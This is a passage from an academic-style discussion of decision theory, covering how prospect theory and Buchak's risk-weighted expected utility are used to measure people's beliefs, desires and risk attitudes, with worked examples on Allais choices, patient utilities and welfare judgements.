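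Still, Bob could have definite preferences even if his choices and prices reveal different ones, just as a room can have a definite temperature even if two faulty thermometers disagree about it. The claim that he has no definite preferences is also most plausible for close comparisons, such as two bets that pay nearly the same on average. No change of procedure is likely to make Bob prefer 10 cents to a dollar, and he will presumably be indifferent between a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails whether he chooses between them or prices them. An interpreter could attribute to Bob only the attitudes that stay the same when the method changes. Those might include his credence in heads and his desire for money, but not an exact degree of risk aversion. This description would be much less precise than the one the representation theorems provide.

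People can also construct a preference and then keep it. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects, who became more consistent with practice, may have been discovering what they wanted, or they may have settled on something and stuck to it. Savage said he had corrected an error, but he too might have been making up his mind for the first time. If so, his preference for the smaller prize was real from then on, but an interpreter could not use it to show that his original answer to Allais had been a mistake.

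## Extracting attitudes with a descriptive theory and judging them by expected utility

Theorists who take the descriptive route usually use prospect theory to find out what a person wants, and then judge her choices by expected utility. Health economists and decision analysts have developed this approach furthest, because they advise patients and must know what the patients want before they can recommend a treatment.

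### Prospect theory's two functions

Expected utility explains a person's attitude to risk entirely by the shape of her utility function. Prospect theory divides the explanation between a value function v, which gives how much a gain or loss matters to her, and a weighting function w, which turns probabilities into decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed these forms:

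v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar won or lost matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, making the loss of a sum matter 2.25 times as much as winning it. If γ were 1, every decision weight would equal the probability. With the estimated values, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

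| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Decision weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

If a gamble has several possible gains, each gain's weight is w(chance of winning at least that much) minus w(chance of winning more). In the Allais gamble L₃, which offers a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing, $5M gets w(0.10) = 0.1863 and $1M gets w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.7253. The remaining 0.088 goes to winning nothing, which has a probability of only 0.01.

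With these weights, one set of utilities can fit both Allais choices. Let u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1 as before.

Preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 0.1863 × u($5M) > 0.1952, so u($5M) must be above 1.05.

Preferring L₄ to L₃ requires 1 > 0.7253 + 0.1863 × u($5M), so u($5M) must be below 1.47.

Expected utility favours the gamble over the certain million if u($5M) is above 1.1. Most of the range from 1.05 to 1.47 is above that, but we can't tell from the two choices where in the range a particular person falls. The value function above doesn't help either. It makes $5M worth 4.1 times as much as $1M, so it wrongly predicts that people will choose L₃ over L₄. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to gambles for a few hundred dollars.

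Their numbers are also medians, from 25 graduate students who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. When the students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. An analyst who applies the median weights to one person's choices may therefore get that person's attitudes quite wrong.

### Indifference between $40 and a gamble

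Suppose Ruth is indifferent between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Let u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. An analyst who assumes that she maximizes expected utility will infer that u($40) = 0.5. An analyst who assumes that she weights probabilities like the median student will infer that u($40) = w(0.5) × 1, or about 0.42.

The second analyst now uses expected utility to advise her. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the $40 has a utility of 0.42, so he tells her to gamble. The first analyst could not give this advice, because he chose her utilities to make the two options equally good.

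If her utility for money is a power function, like v, the first analyst must give it an exponent of about 0.76 and the second about 0.95. So on the second analysis, most of what looked like a declining interest in additional money was probability weighting, and Ruth should refuse any sure amount below about $48 in exchange for the gamble. The analysts also disagree about future choices. If Ruth is offered $40 or a 45% chance of $100, she should take the $40 if its utility is 0.5 and the gamble if its utility is 0.42.

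The second analyst's advice depends on whether the probability weight he used is right for Ruth. About a fifth of the people in Bruhin's experiments weighted probabilities almost linearly. If Ruth is one of them, $40 is halfway in utility between nothing and $100 for her, and the second analyst has told her to gamble when she has no reason to.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) presents a method for measuring Ruth's utilities without knowing her decision weights. The analyst asks her to compare pairs of gambles on the same event, never a gamble with a sure amount.

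He might begin with a coin and these two gambles:

- x₁ dollars on heads, nothing on tails;
- $100 on heads, $50 on tails.

He raises or lowers x₁ until she is indifferent. She gives up $50 on tails by taking the first gamble, and x₁ tells him how much she needs on heads to make up for it. Say her answer is $189. He then puts $189 in place of the $100:

- x₂ dollars on heads, nothing on tails;
- $189 on heads, $50 on tails.

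Suppose she now answers $283. He can continue for as long as he likes, using each answer in the next question.

Let W be the decision weight that Ruth gives to heads. Heads always brings the larger prize, so W stays the same throughout, and tails gets 1 − W. Her first answer means that

W·u($189) + (1 − W)·u($0) = W·u($100) + (1 − W)·u($50)

which rearranges to

W·(u($189) − u($100)) = (1 − W)·(u($50) − u($0))

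Her second answer gives, in the same way,

W·(u($283) − u($189)) = (1 − W)·(u($50) − u($0))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by W leaves

u($283) − u($189) = u($189) − u($100)

She values the step from $100 to $189 exactly as much as the step from $189 to $283. The weight cancels as long as it isn't zero.

The weight affects her answers. The table shows the answers two people would give if both had Tversky and Kahneman's value function for gains but weighted heads differently.

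| Decision weight for heads | Starting sum | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | $100 | $189 | $283 | $381 |
| 0.50 | $100 | $164 | $231 | $300 |

The person who gives heads less weight needs more money on heads to compensate for losing $50 on tails. But the sums in each row are equally spaced in utility, and both rows lie on the same utility curve. An analyst who didn't know how much weight either person gives heads would correctly conclude that they have the same desire for money.

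Because the calculation doesn't use the probability, the analyst can use an event whose probability nobody knows, such as the success of an operation. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the analyst could even just tell a patient that one outcome will "probably" happen. The patient can take the word to mean any probability, as long as she gives it the same weight every time.

Blavatskyy notes that later researchers extended the method to measure the weights as well. Once the analyst knows that $100, $189, $283 and $381 are equally spaced in utility, he can ask Ruth what chance of $381, with $100 otherwise, is as good as $283 for sure. Since $283 is two thirds of the way up the scale, the chance she names must have a decision weight of two thirds. She will say 67% if she maximizes expected utility, or about 86% if she has Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function.

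Wakker and Deneffe tried their trade-off method on money and on years of life. For years of life, 54 students and medical residents imagined choosing between operations. People were more cautious about years of life than about money, and an analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that they valued each extra year less and less, and that this decline was faster than for money. The trade-off method gave similar utility curves for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attributed the extra caution to larger departures from expected utility.

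The method takes more questions than the usual methods, and the gambles are harder to compare. An error in one answer affects all the later ones. If people misweight probabilities because the problem is difficult, as Oprea thinks they often do, a harder question might also change the weight that is supposed to stay constant. Still, the method removes a good deal of guesswork from the descriptive route. It also works for people who think Ruth's 0.42 is a reasonable attitude to risk, since they can accept the same utilities and reject only the advice.

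### Correcting reported beliefs

A similar method works for credences. In a 2009 paper, Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker started from a common way of paying people to state their beliefs honestly, the quadratic scoring rule. Ruth reports a number r between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to rain tomorrow. The experimenter pays her 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. If her credence is p, the payment she can expect on average is

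p·(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)·(1 − r²)

As r rises, average winnings change at the rate 2(p − r), so they are highest when r = p. Someone who wants to maximize them should report her actual credence.

Someone who weights probabilities should not report her actual credence. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.75 and she reports 0.75, she will get 94 cents if it rains and 44 cents if it doesn't. If she reports 0.5, she will get 75 cents either way. Suppose she values money linearly and has Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. Rain then has a decision weight of 0.57, which is also her best report. An experimenter who took 0.57 to be her credence would think her much less confident than she is.

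Offerman and colleagues solve this by first having her report on events with known chances. If she reports 0.57 for a draw she knows has a 75% chance, a report of 0.57 for rain indicates a credence of 0.75. The experimenter needn't know how much of the gap comes from her utilities and how much from her weights, because both affect the two reports equally. The same method works for Bob, who will pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. If he will also pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar with a stated chance of 50%, his credence in heads is 0.5.

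The correction can't recover Ruth's exact credence from a report of 0.5, because with the same weighting function that is her best report for any chance between about 35% and 65%. The correction also assumes that she treats rain as she would treat a known chance. People who prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's urns don't do this, so their corrected numbers may combine a credence with a dislike of unknown odds. Offerman and colleagues allow for this, and suggest using the method to study that dislike.

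### Correcting what patients say they want

Decision analysts traditionally used expected utility both to calculate the best decision and to measure the client's utilities. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed keeping expected utility for the calculation but correcting the measured utilities with prospect theory.

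A patient with chronic pain could have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An analyst asks what chance of a cure would make her indifferent between having the operation and staying as she is. She says 90%. If death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1, then under expected utility her present state has a utility of 0.90.

Prospect theory gives a much lower number. The patient probably takes her present state as the reference point, since it stays fixed while the analyst varies the chance of a cure. If its utility is u, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. For her to be indifferent,

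w⁺(0.9) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.1) × u

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. Putting in the numbers gives 0.712 × (1 − u) = 0.383 × u, so u is about 0.65.

Now suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with a 75% chance of a cure and a 25% chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.75. An analyst who put her present state at 0.90 would tell her to refuse, and one who put it at 0.65 would tell her to accept, so the correction reverses the advice.

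Bleichrodt and colleagues intended such corrections for cases where the analyst cannot question the patient again. If he can, he should point out the inconsistencies in her answers and help her resolve them. But researchers often collect utilities by questionnaire and have only the answers to work with.

Uncorrected answers are suspect partly because they depend on the question. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier study that assumed expected utility and found that the utility of a single health state varied from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method. In the 2001 paper, the correction removed the systematic difference between two common methods. In one, people name a chance of a cure, as our patient did, and in the other they name the number of years in a given state of health that would be as good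 as a gamble.

The 2007 experiment had more mixed results. In three of its five methods, people compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and in the other two they compared two gambles. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, though not completely, and all of its advantage came from the three methods with a sure outcome. When people compared two gambles, expected utility already gave consistent utilities. An analyst might therefore avoid much of the need for correction by never offering a sure outcome. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that probability weighting may have been weaker than usual in the range their gambles used, roughly 10% to 20%, so this result might not hold for other probabilities.

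Abdellaoui (2008) also found that utilities measured with prospect theory did not depend on the probability in the question, which is what we should expect if they represent how much people want the outcomes. These results are evidence that prospect theory describes people's answers fairly well, but they don't establish that the parts of the theory the analyst removes are mistakes.

### Which parameters are desires

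The 2001 proposal treats both probability weighting and loss aversion as biases. An analyst could treat only one of them as a bias, which would considerably change our patient's utility.

| What the analyst removes as a distortion | Utility of her present state | Advice on the 75% operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Probability weighting only | 0.81 | Refuse |
| Loss aversion only | 0.80 | Refuse |
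| Both | 0.65 | Accept |

The patient's answer supports either recommendation. It fits all four rows, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose among them.

Probability weighting is the easier one to count as a distortion. If the patient accepts that her chance of death is 10%, it seems odd to say that she wants it to count as 17%. Evidence that people misvalue riskless sums in a similar way also supports this reading, though critics dispute it. But a patient might say that she knows the odds and doesn't want to gamble with her life, in which case the weight would express something she cares about.

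Loss aversion is harder to classify. A person who hates losing feels worse when she loses. On one view, a description of what she wants should include that, so the 2.25 belongs in her utilities. But she may also expect a loss to feel worse than it will. In experiments with small gambles, Deborah Kermer and colleagues (2006) found that people predicted that losses would affect their feelings more than equal gains, but losing then upset them less than they had predicted. To the extent that her loss aversion reflects this error, an analyst who leaves it in her utilities is basing advice on a bad forecast. Neither explanation fits our patient very well, because she would not feel the loss if the operation killed her.

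Giving people a new reference point, such as an expected payment of $2,000, makes them treat anything less as a loss. Buchak suggests that if this leads them to underestimate how much they would really value those smaller sums, their ideal counterparts should assign the sums higher utilities. An interpreter could then use descriptive research to decide in which direction to adjust the utilities.

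Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment has an example of how much the presentation matters. Subjects named the prize x that made these two gambles equally attractive:

- an even chance of losing $50 or winning $150;
- an even chance of losing $125 or winning x.

The median answer was $301, so people wanted about two extra dollars on the best result for every dollar taken off the worst one. In another question, every sum was $150 higher, so nobody could lose. To match the final sums of someone who received $150 and then answered the first question, people would have had to answer $451. The median answer was $401, or about $1.35 for every dollar taken off the worst result. Being $150 richer cannot plausibly change anyone's desire for money that much, so loss aversion seems to depend on what people treat as zero.

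Bleichrodt and colleagues separate loss aversion from what they call intrinsic utility. In their 2007 paper, they assume that moving the reference point leaves the intrinsic utilities, the weights and the degree of loss aversion unchanged. If that is right, the analyst can remove the effect of the reference point and keep the utilities. But this is an assumption about how the mind works, and a good fit to people's choices is only indirect evidence for it.

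An analyst may also sort the parameters by whether expected utility permits them. He then counts the curvature of the utility function as desire, because the theory permits it, and counts probability weighting and a shifting reference point as distortion, because the theory forbids them. He can do this if he already has good arguments for expected utility. But he cannot then cite the corrected desires as evidence that people really want to maximize expected utility, because he removed everything that suggested otherwise.

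### Holding desires fixed

Even if the analyst has found Ruth's real utilities, it doesn't follow that she ought to take the gamble. Buchak points out that "maximize expected utility" can mean two things. On the narrow-scope reading, you should maximize the expectation of the utilities you have. On the wide-scope reading, there should be some utility function whose expectation you maximize.

The two readings differ on what is required of the man who will pay $200 for a radio only as part of the price of a new car, though he wants $200 more than he wants a radio. Under the narrow-scope norm, he should stop paying for the radio. He could satisfy the wide-scope norm equally well by coming to want the radio more than the $200. Buchak grants that knowing his desires doesn't settle which change he should make, since his preference for buying the radio with the car might matter more to him than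 the desires it conflicts with.

Ruth has the same choice. She could keep her desires and start taking gambles like the one she was offered. Or she could keep her indifference and change her desires for money so that $40 was halfway in value between nothing and $100 for her. If she also stopped weighting probabilities, her preferences would satisfy every axiom of expected utility. Only the narrow-scope norm requires her to gamble, so the descriptive route depends on that norm.

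This is awkward because the usual arguments for expected utility support the wide-scope norm. According to Buchak, decision theory was originally narrow-scope. Its founders treated money as having a fixed, objective value, and justified maximizing its expectation mainly by how well a person would do in the long run. Most theorists today prefer the wide-scope norm and defend it with arguments for the axioms. But obeying the axioms is equivalent only to satisfying the wide-scope norm. An argument that Ruth's preferences should be transitive, or should satisfy independence, gives her no reason to become consistent by changing her choices rather than her desires.

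One can close the gap with Hume's view that reason cannot criticize desires. If reason can't require Ruth to change how she values money, it can only require her to change her choice. Someone who thinks that people can have good reasons to revise their desires will want a further argument. The analyst might say that he was hired to help Ruth get what she wants, and that trying to change it would be overstepping. That is a sensible rule for advisers, but it doesn't show that Ruth would be irrational to change her desires herself.

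If utilities are real strengths of desire, the wide-scope norm also has a problem, because someone could maximize the expectation of a utility function that isn't hers. Suppose Ruth's real utility for $40 is 0.42, but she consistently chooses as if it were 0.5. She satisfies the axioms but repeatedly turns down gambles that would serve her desires better. A theorist who thinks desires have real strengths should want a norm that Ruth's choices violate.

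### One theory for description and another for advice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects the division of labour itself. In a 2009 book, he distinguishes three jobs that decision theory is supposed to do: help a person deliberate, allow others to assess her choice, and explain and predict what she does. He argues that no single version of the theory can do even two of these jobs, because their requirements conflict.

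One of his examples is a disease expected to kill 600 people. To explain why someone prefers saving 200 people for certain but won't accept 400 certain deaths, we need a theory on which these are different outcomes in her mind, but to criticize her for it, we need one on which they are the same outcome.

The descriptive route comes close to using a different theory for each job. Bermúdez rejects that approach because he thinks the jobs cannot be separated. He argues that we ought to bring our judgements of probability and value into line with the axioms only because we deliberate with those judgements, so a theory that cannot guide deliberation cannot be a standard for assessing it. Decision theory can guide deliberation, in turn, only because it makes our ordinary ideas of belief and desire precise, and if it does that, it should also explain what rational people do. He concludes that decision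 theory cannot do any of the three jobs of guiding deliberation, assessing it and explaining what rational people do.

In her review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) accepts most of the first half of this but doubts the second, and she argues that the two halves conflict. In the book's middle chapters, Bermúdez says that we assess a person partly on things she can't deliberate about, such as whether she set up the problem properly. If so, the authority of an assessment cannot come only from its use in deliberation. Also, if a theory could do one job only by doing the others, failing at one would mean failing at all of them, yet Bermúdez himself says that some versions of the theory can guide action but cannot assess it.

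Ruth's case supports Buchak on this point. Ruth can't tell by introspection that she gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, so the analyst's assessment uses something she couldn't have used herself. Once he has explained his assessment, though, she can take it into account the next time someone offers her a gamble.

But Bermúdez's worry about a shared idea of desire is harder to dismiss. An analyst who measures a quantity with prospect theory and then averages it as expected utility theory does needs some reason to think that both theories are about the same quantity. Wakker and Deneffe raise a similar difficulty for the simplest way of measuring utility, which is to ask people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100. Even if someone maximizes expected utility, her ratings may not be the numbers whose average she maximizes. They might be the squares of those numbers, for example, which would put the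 outcomes in the same order.

The trade-off method does better than ratings because, if Ruth maximized expected utility, it would yield the utilities whose average she maximizes. But she doesn't, so to apply the result to her, we have to suppose that equal steps in her present utilities would still be equal if she stopped weighting probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg's objection to claims about what people would want if they were consistent also applies here.

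Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that credences and utilities should be psychologically real if we want to describe people, but that for normative purposes we can't do without the view that they merely represent preferences. This fits badly with the descriptive route, which takes real utilities from a descriptive theory and uses them in the norm.

If u only summarizes consistent preferences, there is little need to ask why Ruth should care about the *average* of her utilities, because the theorem constructs u so that she always prefers the higher average. But if u measures how strongly she wants things, she could reasonably ask why she shouldn't also care about the worst that could happen. The analyst can't answer by citing the theorem, because it is about preferences she doesn't have. He needs to argue that someone with desires of that strength should maximize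 the average. Thoma, who treats utilities as redescriptions of choice, would instead question the use of a descriptive theory to extract Ruth's attitudes.

### Judging people's welfare

Economists also use these methods to judge whether people's choices are good for them. In a 2016 paper, Glenn Harrison and Jia Min Ng estimated people's attitudes to risk from one set of laboratory choices between lotteries, then offered them insurance against losses with known probabilities. They used the estimated attitudes to calculate how much each person gained or lost from each insurance decision. Many people bought policies that made them worse off or turned down ones that would have helped. Economists often judge an insurance scheme by how many people sign up, but Harrison and Ng found this a misleading guide to how much it helped people.

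Unlike Bleichrodt and colleagues, Harrison and Ng included probability weights in the standard by which they judged a person's insurance choices, if her lottery choices showed that she weighted probabilities. Suppose a woman values money linearly, has a 10% chance of losing $100, and gives that chance the median weight of 0.17. An insurer offers to cover the loss for $12.

| Standard | Value of the cover | Effect of buying at $12 |
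|---|---|---|
| Her own decision weights | 0.17 × $100 = $17 | gains $5 |
| Expected utility | 0.10 × $100 = $10 | loses $2 |

Harrison and Ng's approach would count the purchase as good for her, while the descriptive route would count it as a small mistake, even though both start from her choices and use the same estimates.

Also in 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden published an influential criticism of attempts to remove errors from people's preferences, including the 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker. They argued that this practice, which they called "preference purification", treats each human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent maximizes expected utility, but the shell distorts its preferences before they reach the outside world. Infante and colleagues said that nobody had any psychological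 evidence for such an agent.

They illustrated the point with a man named Joe, who takes cake if the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit if it puts fruit there. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Nothing in that description guarantees that SuperReasoner would choose the same dessert whichever one was at the front. He might feel more like cake when he sees it first, and reasoning would not reveal an error in that. Similarly, perfect reasoning would stop Ruth from making arithmetic mistakes, but it might leave her just as reluctant to gamble.

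Daniel Hausman replied that correcting people's preferences doesn't require assuming they have an inner agent with complete and consistent preferences. Economists care about preferences because they are evidence of what is good for people, and evidence can be misleading. If someone drinks petrol because she thinks it is water, we can say that her choice is a bad guide to her welfare without supposing she has an inner agent. An analyst could treat Ruth's choices the same way and correct them only where he has found a definite mistake.

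Hausman's reply works well for mistakes that we can identify separately, such as false beliefs. It supports the full descriptive route less well, because the analyst wants a precise utility function for Ruth, and an expected utility calculation requires numbers for everything she might get. If he corrects only the mistakes he can identify, he may learn only that $40 is worth between 0.42 and 0.5 to her. He could then advise her to take a 60% chance of $100 over the $40, but he couldn't advise her on a 45% chance.

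Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross instead follow Daniel Dennett, for whom beliefs and desires are patterns in a person's behaviour as a whole, in the surroundings in which she acts. On this view, an economist who estimates Ruth's attitudes is describing such a pattern, and he needn't find anything inside her that corresponds to u. In a 2017 paper, they argued that prospect theory is the wrong descriptive theory for many people. Some people's choices fit expected utility, and prospect theory fits fewer of the rest than does a theory that weights probabilities but has no reference point or loss aversion. They thought that judgements about welfare should take account of these differences.

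If they are right, an analyst who applies the median loss aversion of 2.25 to every patient will correct many of them for loss aversion they don't have. If he removed only the weighting in our patient's case, her utility would be 0.81, and he should advise her to refuse the operation. But Harrison and Ross don't require him to remove the weighting either. They avoid assuming an inner rational agent partly by including a person's own way of handling risk in the standard, whereas the descriptive approach judges everyone by expected utility.

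## Adopting a norm that lies closer to actual choice

An analyst who takes the descriptive route finds that Ruth gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, and tells her to choose as if the weight were 0.5. An analyst who adopts the revised norm can measure the same weight and infer the same utilities, but has no reason to correct her. Buchak's norm lets people decide how much the worse outcomes of a gamble should count, so Ruth can rationally find $40 just as good as an even chance of $100.

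### How the risk function works

One can calculate an option's expected utility in steps. Start with the utility of its worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by her credence that she will get at least that much. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) follows the same steps but applies the risk function r to each of those credences first. Let O₁ to Oₙ be the outcomes of option A from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be her credence that she will get Oᵢ or something better. Then:

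REU(A) = u(O₁) + r(P₂)·(u(O₂) − u(O₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)·(u(Oₙ) − u(Oₙ₋₁))

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 100 units of utility or winning 200. If r(p) = p², the bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so the person should refuse it, even though its expected utility is 50.

The risk function r must map numbers from 0 to 1 to numbers from 0 to 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. It must also be strictly increasing, so a better chance always gets more weight, and continuous, so a tiny change in credence never makes the weight jump. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, so the new norm permits everything expected utility permits and a good deal more, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out. Someone whose r(p) is below p everywhere between 0 and 1 is cautious, and someone with r(p) = √p seeks risk.

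The formula is older than Buchak's theory. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that it is identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe behaviour. According to *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024), the formula also agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory for gains, although prospect theory needs a reference point as well. Both of Ruth's analysts can therefore use the same numbers while disagreeing about whether her weights are a mistake.

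Buchak argues that people who violate expected utility need not be irrational, because taking the means to your ends doesn't always require maximizing it. If you know where each option leads, you should take the one that leads to the result you want most. If you don't know, you have to trade off a better result in one state of the world against a worse result in another, and taking the means to your ends doesn't settle how to do this. In expected utility theory, only the average utility matters. Buchak thinks a person may also care about features of the gamble as a whole, such as the worst that could happen or how spread out the results are. She thinks how much these features matter is up to the person, as credences and utilities are.

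Easwaran explains that Buchak makes r strictly increasing because she thinks means-ends reasoning requires every possible improvement to count for something. A person who looked only at the worst outcome of each option would break this rule, since she would not care whether the other outcomes got better. Easwaran extends the theory to people who give the worst outcome priority over all the others but still count improvements elsewhere.

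A risk function can also meet all four conditions and still seem excessive. Bob will pay only 10 cents for an even chance of a dollar, so r(0.5) is 0.1 for him. He would refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss unless he could win more than $900. He is rational by this norm, but Buchak allows that we can still ask whether his way of weighting outcomes is reasonable, just as we can ask whether someone's consistent beliefs fit the evidence.

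### The Allais choices

To show that both Allais choices can be rational, Buchak uses r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M.

| Gamble | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| L₄: $1M for certain | 1 | 1 |
| L₃: 10% chance of $5M, 89% chance of $1M | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
| L₂: 11% chance of $1M | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L₁: 10% chance of $5M | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 |

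L₄ beats L₃, and L₁ beats L₂. Other utilities also give this result. With the same risk function, preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01 × (u($5M) − 1), so u($5M) must be below 2.99. Preferring L₄ to L₃ requires 0.01 × u($5M) > 0.0121, so u($5M) must be above 1.21. Under expected utility, no value worked because u($5M) had to be both below and above 1.1.

An interpreter who uses this norm doesn't have to decide which of the two choices was a mistake, because the person's ideal counterpart makes both.

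The norm achieves this by giving up part of the independence axiom. In L₁ and L₂, the 89% that the gambles share pays nothing, which is the worst result of either. In L₃ and L₄ it pays $1M, and the worst result of L₃ is now a rare disaster that gets extra weight. A change to a shared prize can reverse a preference only if it changes how the outcomes rank. Suppose one of three equally likely tickets will win, and you have these options:

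- $10 on ticket 1, $6 on ticket 2, nothing on ticket 3;
- $10 on ticket 1, $2 on ticket 2, $2 on ticket 3.

Raising the prize on ticket 1 to $20 in both options must not change your preference, because ticket 1 already gave the best result. Lowering the prize to nothing may reverse your preference. For example, someone who values money linearly and has r(p) = p² prefers the first option when ticket 1 pays $10 or $20, and the second when it pays nothing.

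Buchak's example of a risk function, r(p) = p², can't fit all the common patterns, though. In the common-ratio experiment, most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0 and 4,000 has utility 1, the first preference requires u(3,000) > r(0.8), and the second requires u(3,000) < r(0.2)/r(0.25). With r(p) = p², both limits are 0.64. The two limits are equal for any power of p, so no power function fits both preferences. The average of p and p² allows both when u(3,000) is between 0.72 and 0.77.

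A preference for long shots requires yet another shape of weighting function. Someone who values money linearly and prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 to a certain 5 must give that chance a weight above 0.001. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains does this, and it meets all four of Buchak's conditions. If money is valued linearly, the function also fits people who prefer a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Those choices require r(0.8) to be below 0.75 and r(0.2) to be above 0.25, and the function gives 0.61 and 0.26.

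So the formula can fit more behaviour than the usual argument for it supports. Many people who make the Allais choices say that the worst outcome matters especially to them, which is a reason for r to lie below p. But giving extra weight to the best outcome when it is very unlikely needs a different defence.

A theorist could also use these examples to argue against changing the norm. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory can, but this brings back the problem of how freely one may redescribe outcomes.

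### Measuring belief through a risk function

If a person follows Buchak's norm, Ramsey's formula gives the decision weight r(p(E)) of an event E instead of the credence p(E). To separate the two, Neth first uses the person's preferences alone to find events whose probability the interpreter knows.

He starts with Ramsey's even-odds test, which doesn't depend on expected utility. If Bob doesn't care whether a prize is on heads or on tails, then r(p(heads)) = r(p(tails)). Since r is strictly increasing, equal weights imply equal credences, so Bob must think heads and tails equally likely.

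The same test works for a lottery with any number of tickets. If Bob doesn't care which of four tickets carries the prize, he gives each a credence of 1/4, and he gives 3/4 to the event that one of the first three wins. The interpreter can ask how much Bob would pay to receive a dollar if one of the first k tickets wins. Bob values money linearly, so the price in dollars is r(k/4). Suppose his risk function is r(p) = p^3.32, which gives an even chance the known weight of 0.1.

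| Winning tickets out of four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Bob will pay for the bet | 1¢ | 10¢ | 38¢ | 100¢ |

Larger lotteries fill in the gaps. Because r is continuous, its values at all the fractions determine it everywhere.

The interpreter can then use the table to infer Bob's credence from the price he will pay. If he will pay at most 38 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, his credence in rain is about 0.75. Ramsey's formula would have given 0.38. If he will pay at most 5 cents, his credence lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a lottery with ten tickets would show that it is just above 0.4.

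Neth also describes a more direct way to find credences. The interpreter can ask whether Bob would rather get the dollar if it rains or if one of the first k of ten tickets wins. If he prefers betting on rain to betting on seven tickets, but not to betting on eight, his credence in rain is between 0.7 and 0.8. The interpreter doesn't need to know Bob's risk function or the utility of a dollar, and so can discover what Bob believes while knowing very little about what he wants.

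Measuring r is more demanding, because Neth assumes that the interpreter already knows the person's utilities. The trade-off method can measure them, and Neth mentions that Buchak's theory has a similar condition for comparing differences in utility. He leaves open how to measure beliefs and risk attitudes when we know nothing about the person's utilities.

The method also assumes that the person's preferences fit Buchak's norm, that there are outcomes fine-grained enough to match every bet, and that she regards some lotteries of every size as fair. Neth gives a way to check whether she thinks a lottery is fair but no way to find one, though he considers fair lotteries a mild idealization. Measuring the whole risk function r would take infinitely many questions, but a few dozen would be enough for most purposes. Buchak had already proved a representation theorem for her norm, which shows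 that suitable preferences determine a unique credence function, a unique risk function, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Neth adds a procedure for finding them.

Neth's procedure doesn't require a different norm of rationality. He claims only that Buchak's theory is better than expected utility for describing and interpreting people, and he takes no position on whether it is rational to be sensitive to risk in the way her theory describes. An analyst could use fair lotteries to find Bob's credence and still tell him to maximize expected utility.

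### What the norm still counts as a lapse

Someone whose choices change with how the options are described still violates Buchak's norm. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the certain sum when the options were described as gains and gambled when they were described as losses. If one person would make both choices, no risk function can represent both as strict preferences.

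The interpreter must now look for her ideal counterpart among the sets of preferences that obey the new norm. The closest one is always at least as close as before, because the new norm also permits the preferences of expected utility maximizers. But reversing either choice would make her consistent, so he still needs other evidence, such as what she says when she sees the two descriptions side by side.

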